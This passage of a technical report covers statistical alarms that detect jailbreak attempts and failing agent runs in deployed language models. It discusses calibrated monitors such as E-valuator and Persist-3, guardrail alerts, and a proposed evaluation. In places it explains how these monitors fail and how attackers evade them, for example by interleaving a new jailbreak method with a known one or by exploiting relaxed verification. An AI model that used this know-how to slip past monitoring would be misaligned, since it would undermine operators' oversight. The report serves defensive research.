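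Operators can cause a similar problem when they use relaxed verification to save time. Relaxed verification accepts some draft tokens that the standard rule would reject, for example by adding a constant to the acceptance probability. In the earlier example, adding 0.3 would raise the acceptance rate from 50% to 71%, which would look healthier, but it would also make the model easier to attack by raising the share of responses that begin with "Sure" from 20% to 41%.

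Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with six relaxed methods at a range of settings, mainly by how much of the large model's advantage over the draft model remained. For the Qwen3 pair, about 74% remained on security tests and 90% on programming and mathematics. On the jailbreak prompts alone, the average result corresponds to attack success rising from 10.5% to about 26%. For several methods, security began to decline at acceptance rates of around 0.3, while programming and mathematics did not decline until about 0.7. An operator who checked only ordinary performance could therefore choose a setting that had already weakened the model's defences.

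The first few tokens matter most because they often determine whether the model refuses. On jailbreaks, using the standard rule for just the first token recovered 27 percentage points of the lost advantage for the Qwen3 pair, but only 4 points for a Llama 3 pair. Using it for the first four tokens recovered 32 points for the Llama 3 pair. Neither change slowed the system noticeably.

An operator who wants both the speed and the signal could use the relaxed rule but log what the standard rule would have done. The system already has both models' probabilities for each proposed token, so this needs no extra sampling. The logged rate would still measure agreement between two models, but it would not change just because someone had adjusted the acceptance rule.

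## Experiments with calibrated alarms

The false-alarm rates calculated for single prompts rested on assumed values of p(x). An operator can avoid such assumptions by setting the alarm's threshold from labelled examples. Three recent studies test whether the promised false-alarm rates hold on real model output. They use scores from judge models and the internal activity of the model under attack as signals instead of sample counts, but an operator could calibrate a sample count in much the same way.

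### E-valuator

An AI agent works through a task in steps, and a model called a verifier scores each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns these scores into an alarm for runs that will end in a wrong answer. A false alarm here is an alarm on a run that would have succeeded.

If the operator knew how scores behave in both kinds of run, the best evidence after t steps would be the likelihood ratio

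M = p₀(scores so far) / p₁(scores so far),

where p₀ is the probability density of the scores in failed runs and p₁ is their density in successful ones. This is an e-value, so by Ville's inequality an alarm at 1/α would go off in at most a share α of successful runs.

In practice, the operator has to estimate the ratio from labelled runs. E-valuator trains a simple classifier for each step, which estimates g, the chance of success given the scores so far. By Bayes' rule,

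M = (1 − g)/g · π/(1 − π),

where π is the share of all runs that succeed. If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier now gives this one a 20% chance, M = 4 × 1.5 = 6. With α = 10% the threshold is 10, so the run continues.

An error in the estimated ratio can break the guarantee. Suppose a low score appears in 15% of successful runs and 60% of failed ones. The true ratio for a low score is 4, which is too small to raise an alarm. But if the operator estimates the ratio using only twenty successful runs, there is a 14% chance that exactly one of them has a low score. In that case, the estimated ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12, every low score raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is 15% instead of the guaranteed 10%.

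The calibrated version of E-valuator keeps the estimated ratio but replaces the threshold of 1/α. The operator sets aside some successful runs that the classifiers have not seen and records the highest value M reached in each. The method then sets the threshold above the value that exactly 10% of these maxima exceed, because using that value would put the true false-alarm rate above 10% about half the time. It uses the binomial distribution to choose a threshold that keeps the chance of exceeding 10% below a second limit, δ. This works for any score, however badly estimated, because it relies only on how high the score went in successful runs.

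The guarantee requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, where n is the number of successful runs set aside. If n is too small to satisfy this, the threshold is infinite and the alarm never goes off. Sadhuka and colleagues give nine-tenths of the permitted false-alarm rate to α and one-tenth to δ. A permitted rate of 10% then requires at least 49 runs, 1% requires 765, and 0.1% requires about 10,200.

They tested the method with three agents on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three sets of general or medical questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). They calibrated on 20% of the runs, tested on the rest, and repeated this over 50 random splits. The calibrated version stayed within every limit they tried on all six datasets. A version that used a variant of Ville's threshold with the estimated ratios exceeded its limit on four of the six.

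The results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40% show the differences between the methods:

| Alarm | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The last two rows are not a fair comparison of power, because the raw score's false alarm rate was less than a third of the 40% limit. The verifier on this dataset wrote its probabilities as text, so it may have used too few distinct values for any threshold to give a rate near the limit. A 40% limit is also far too high for a security alarm.

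The verifiers were weak. Averaged over all steps, they scored a random successful run above a random failed one only 59 to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The false-alarm rate still stayed within the limit, because a bad verifier makes a calibrated alarm catch fewer failures but doesn't invalidate the limit.

Accurate probabilities do not control false alarms without this extra step. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a verifier that accurately assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the rest. An operator who stops every run with a chance of 1% or less would lose about half of all successes, rather than the 1% they might expect, because the low-scoring group is so large. ProbGuard's predicted risks would have the same problem if used as an alarm, so an operator would need to set the threshold using labelled harmless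 prompts.

### A single threshold does nearly as well

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simpler design. It raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold by risk control, which means choosing the most sensitive setting whose error rate on labelled data is still low enough. One version limits the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. If R is the share of n safe calibration cases that a threshold flags, the threshold must satisfy

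(n/(n + 1)) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit. With 99 safe cases and a limit of 10%, it may flag at most nine of them. A stricter version holds the rate below ε in all but a small share of calibration sets, at the price of a more cautious threshold.

The MATH experiments used solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and by Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. Both single-threshold versions and the calibrated E-valuator stayed within their false-alarm limits. The "anytime" version of E-valuator, which uses the threshold 1/α, exceeded its limit on Mistral when the limit was 5% or 10%. Estimation error probably does the most harm at low limits, which security alarms need, because an alarm then requires a very high ratio, and such ratios depend on scores that are rare in successful runs.

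The stricter single threshold had about the same power as the calibrated E-valuator. The single thresholds raised alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than either version of E-valuator. But the delay is measured only on the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also caught difficult cases late would look slower.

This result conflicts with the HotpotQA table, where a calibrated threshold on the raw score had less than half the power of E-valuator. It also conflicts with Sadhuka and colleagues' results on MATH, where E-valuator needed an average of 5.5 steps to detect a failure at a limit of 30%, while every alternative, including the calibrated raw score, needed at least 6.8. The two studies used different verifiers. On MATH, Schirmer and colleagues used a newer model trained to check mathematical steps, and the density ratio may add less when the score is already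 good.

The experiments also covered harmful content, using two datasets. The first, from Anthropic, contains conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and Llama Guard scored each turn. The second, FineHarm, contains single exchanges, and a small model trained on the same dataset scored each token. All the monitors kept false alarms within their limits. The calibrated E-valuator had the highest power on the conversations, but no monitor exceeded 80%. On FineHarm, the single thresholds had the highest power, close to 100%. The small model was trained on examples much like the test cases, so power against new kinds of attack could be lower.

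A verifier takes extra computing time, so the experiments also included a signal that needs almost none: the lowest log-probability the model gave to any token it wrote in each step. On Mistral's solutions, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this signal reached a power of around 50%, while the trained verifier exceeded 90%. Flagging 30% of cases at random would give a power of 30%, so the log-probability signal was only moderately better than chance. Counting samples avoids extra computation only in a system that already rejects and redraws outputs.

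Calibration is simple for a sample count. If sampling stops at the first acceptance, the number of rejections contains all the evidence, and no ratio needs to be estimated as long as more rejections make an attack likelier. In the earlier example, where p follows a Beta(4,1) distribution among harmless prompts, 1.4% of harmless prompts produce at least four straight rejections and 0.8% produce at least five. With a 1% limit on false alarms and 999 labelled harmless prompts, risk control would most often set the threshold at five, even if the operator knew nothing about the distribution. The calculation that assumed p = 0.8 for every prompt gave a threshold of three, which would flag 2.9% of harmless prompts.

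### When the prompts change

All of these guarantees require new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A new kind of attack does not affect the false-alarm guarantee, which concerns only harmless prompts, but it can reduce the power to almost nothing. Schirmer and colleagues can also calibrate the threshold on unsafe examples to limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but that guarantee does not cover attacks unlike those examples.

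A change in the harmless prompts does break the false-alarm guarantee. In the service described earlier, where 1% of harmless prompts have p = 0.3, an alarm that goes off after four straight rejections flags 0.24% of harmless prompts. If the service opens in a new country and the share of these prompts rises to 10%, the same alarm flags 2.4%.

Those extra alarms are wrong about individual users but useful to the operator as evidence of a distribution shift. If the threshold is calibrated so that at most 1% of harmless prompts raise an alarm, 10,000 prompts should produce about 100 alarms or fewer, and 150 would be very unlikely by chance. An operator can therefore use the calibrated threshold for single prompts and run CUSUM or an e-detector on the rate of alarms.

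### Detecting a new kind of jailbreak

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, address the arrival of a new attack directly. They assume that the operator has examples of several known attack methods and a stream of attack prompts, and ask whether the recent prompts come from a method outside the known ones. Their detector, Persist-3, reads the numbers that represent each prompt inside the model before it responds, and works as follows:

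1. Measure how far the new prompt's representation is from the typical representation for each known attack method.
2. Convert each distance to a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of that method's calibration prompts that are at least as far away. If 4 of 99 calibration prompts are, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5%.
3. For each method, average −ln(p-value) over the last ten prompts.
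4. Take the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the known method that explains the recent prompts best.
5. Raise an alarm when this number stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Step 4 prevents an alarm whenever any known method fits, so an attacker who moves from one known method to another should seldom trigger one. Step 5 removes chance crossings. Requiring three crossings would normally lower the power, but it also lets the operator use a lower threshold for the same false-alarm rate. In tests on short streams, Persist-3 detected 47% of new methods, compared with 21% for a detector that raised an alarm at the first crossing. Requiring four crossings raised detection to 52% but made it about one prompt slower.

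The main experiment used eleven attack methods and four fairly small open models. Each run treated one method as unknown and calibrated the detector only on the others. In streams of 1,000 prompts that switched halfway to the unknown method, Persist-3 detected the switch 46% of the time. A rival detector, which used the e-detector recursion to accumulate evidence over the whole stream, detected it 65% of the time. Neither raised an alarm in any of the 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method, and each did so in less than 1% of streams that switched between known methods.

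These false alarms all came from streams of known attacks with no harmless prompts, so the experiment does not measure the false-alarm rate for innocent users. An operator would first need another filter to pick out the attacks.

False-alarm rates also depend on stream length. In a follow-up test with fixed thresholds, lengthening the streams from 40 prompts to 1,000 raised the false-alarm rate of Persist-3 from 0.05% to 1%. For the detector that accumulated evidence, the rate rose from zero to 14.8%. Qian and colleagues note that choosing a threshold on validation streams does not by itself guarantee a given false-alarm rate.

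New attacks that resembled a known one were much harder to detect. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between detection and the distance to the closest known method was 0.98. An attacker could also hide a new method by mixing it with an old one. When streams alternated between the two every three prompts, the detector raised an alarm during only 8% of the new-method segments, although 61% of the streams had at least one such alarm.

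Adding Persist-3 to two existing guardrails raised the share of successful attacks they blocked from 39.7% to 47.1% for one and from 30.4% to 37.4% for the other. This required sending another 8 to 12% of the prompts in those streams for stricter review. The calculation assumes that the review stops every attack it receives.

An operator could replace the distance in step 1 with a sample count. The p-value of a count of five would then be roughly the share of calibration prompts that took at least five samples. If the calibration prompts were harmless and grouped by subject or language, an alarm would mean the recent counts were too high to fit any familiar kind of harmless traffic.

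### Alarms in deployed systems

Cloud and security companies already publish alarms based on repeated blocks. The examples below count blocked requests, flagged content or suspected attacks, but not how often a system redrew a response or abstained after too many tries. AI developers may keep such records without publishing them.

The closest example is a rule from the security software company Elastic for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) describes an alert that goes off when one user's requests to a model violate the operator's guardrails more than once in a session. Elastic rates the alert as medium severity and lists misunderstandings and overly strict policies as possible causes of false alarms. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request*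 covers a single request that violates several policies.

If a guardrail blocks a response and the user resends the same prompt, the user is in effect redrawing, and Elastic's first rule counts the rejected draws. Users will probably change the prompt more often than they resend it. The rule's false-alarm rate depends heavily on how often harmless prompts trigger the guardrail. In a session of 20 independent prompts, the rule flags 0.4% of innocent users if one harmless prompt in 200 triggers the guardrail, but 26% if one in 20 does. An operator could use risk control to choose a better threshold than "more than once".

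Microsoft scores possible abuse of its Azure OpenAI service by how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score because they suggest intent. An AI model or a person then reviews flagged cases, and a customer who doesn't fix the problem can lose access. Microsoft's security product also sends an alert when a filter blocks a jailbreak attempt. A Microsoft blog post includes a sample rule for detecting three or more suspected attacks from the same network address. The post describes the period as ten minutes, but the sample code counts attacks by the day.

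Amazon provides the data needed for a service-wide alarm. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists a count of the requests in which a guardrail intervened, which operators can split by policy and by whether the guardrail was checking a prompt or a response. AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* explains how to set an alarm on this count. If a service checks each response once, the share of responses that the content policy blocks is the first-draw rejection rate, and the operator could run CUSUM on it today without drawing extra responses.

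### An experiment on the sample count itself

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse of the sample count, which is the number of responses a model generates until it produces an unsafe one. Under a harmlessness test, this number averages 5 for a prompt with p = 0.8 and 1.05 for one with p = 0.05. The paper predicts a lower bound on it for each prompt, with a guarantee on how often the bound holds. The method comes from survival analysis, which was designed for studies that end before every patient has had the event of interest. A system that abstains after ten draws produces the same kind of data, because N is known only to be more than ten. The method is meant for evaluating a model's safety, not for raising an alarm on live traffic.

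To test the alarm directly, researchers could start by drawing 20 responses to every prompt, without stopping at the first acceptance, and storing each response with its verdicts from a harmlessness test and a helpfulness test. They could then apply any stopping rule to the same stored responses, including consecutive rejections, Wald's test and the four-in-five rule. A slower judge, with people checking a sample, would identify harmful responses that had passed.

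The prompts should include ordinary traffic from a real service, harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and harmless prompts in languages or on subjects missing from the calibration data. For attacks, the researchers could reuse the eleven methods that Qian and colleagues tested, again leaving one out at a time. They should also test an attacker who knows about the alarm and looks for harmful responses that pass the acceptance test. At least one base model should be a strong current one, since nearly all the evidence on repeated sampling comes from small models.

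Calibrating an alarm to a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% by the method of Sadhuka and colleagues would require at least 10,200 labelled harmless prompts. Checking the calibrated alarm would require more, because a true rate of 0.1% would produce only about 100 false alarms in 100,000 fresh harmless prompts, enough to measure the rate to within about a fifth of its value. Testing 500 attacks per jailbreak method would measure the share of attacks detected with a margin of error of at most about 4 percentage points.

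The researchers should calibrate every alarm on the same harmless prompts and to the same limit, and compare these four:

| Alarm | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Sample count | How well the proposal works |
| Judge's score on the first response | Whether redrawing adds any information |
| Classifier that reads only the prompt | Whether the same computation would do more good elsewhere |
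| Prompt classifier and sample count together | Whether the count catches attacks that the classifier misses |

The prompt classifier should get as much computation as the sample count, because comparison with a tiny classifier would make the sample count look better than it is. Suppose the base model and the judge each have 8 billion parameters, a prompt has 200 tokens, a response has 500, and each draw is accepted with probability p = 0.8. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. Each prompt needs a quarter of an extra draw on average, which adds 125 tokens of writing and 175 tokens of judging. A classifier with 12 billion parameters could read the prompt with the same computation. If the operator would not otherwise use a judge, the computation for judging the first response counts too, and the classifier could have 40 billion parameters.

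The experiments would mainly measure the false-alarm rate for each kind of harmless prompt, the power against each attack method, the number of draws before the alarm goes off, and the number of harmful responses that reach the user. Power should be reported separately by how often the attack works, because most jailbreak prompts in the collection that Gupta and colleagues tested seldom or never produced a harmful response. An alarm that missed those prompts could still catch the dangerous ones.

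To test for distribution shift, the researchers could arrange the stored prompts in streams that change partway through to either a new attack or a new kind of harmless question. They would measure the average run length before the change and the detection delay after it. They should also test a change detector that uses only the prompt classifier's scores. Any advantage of the count over the classifier is most likely to appear on attack methods left out of the training data.
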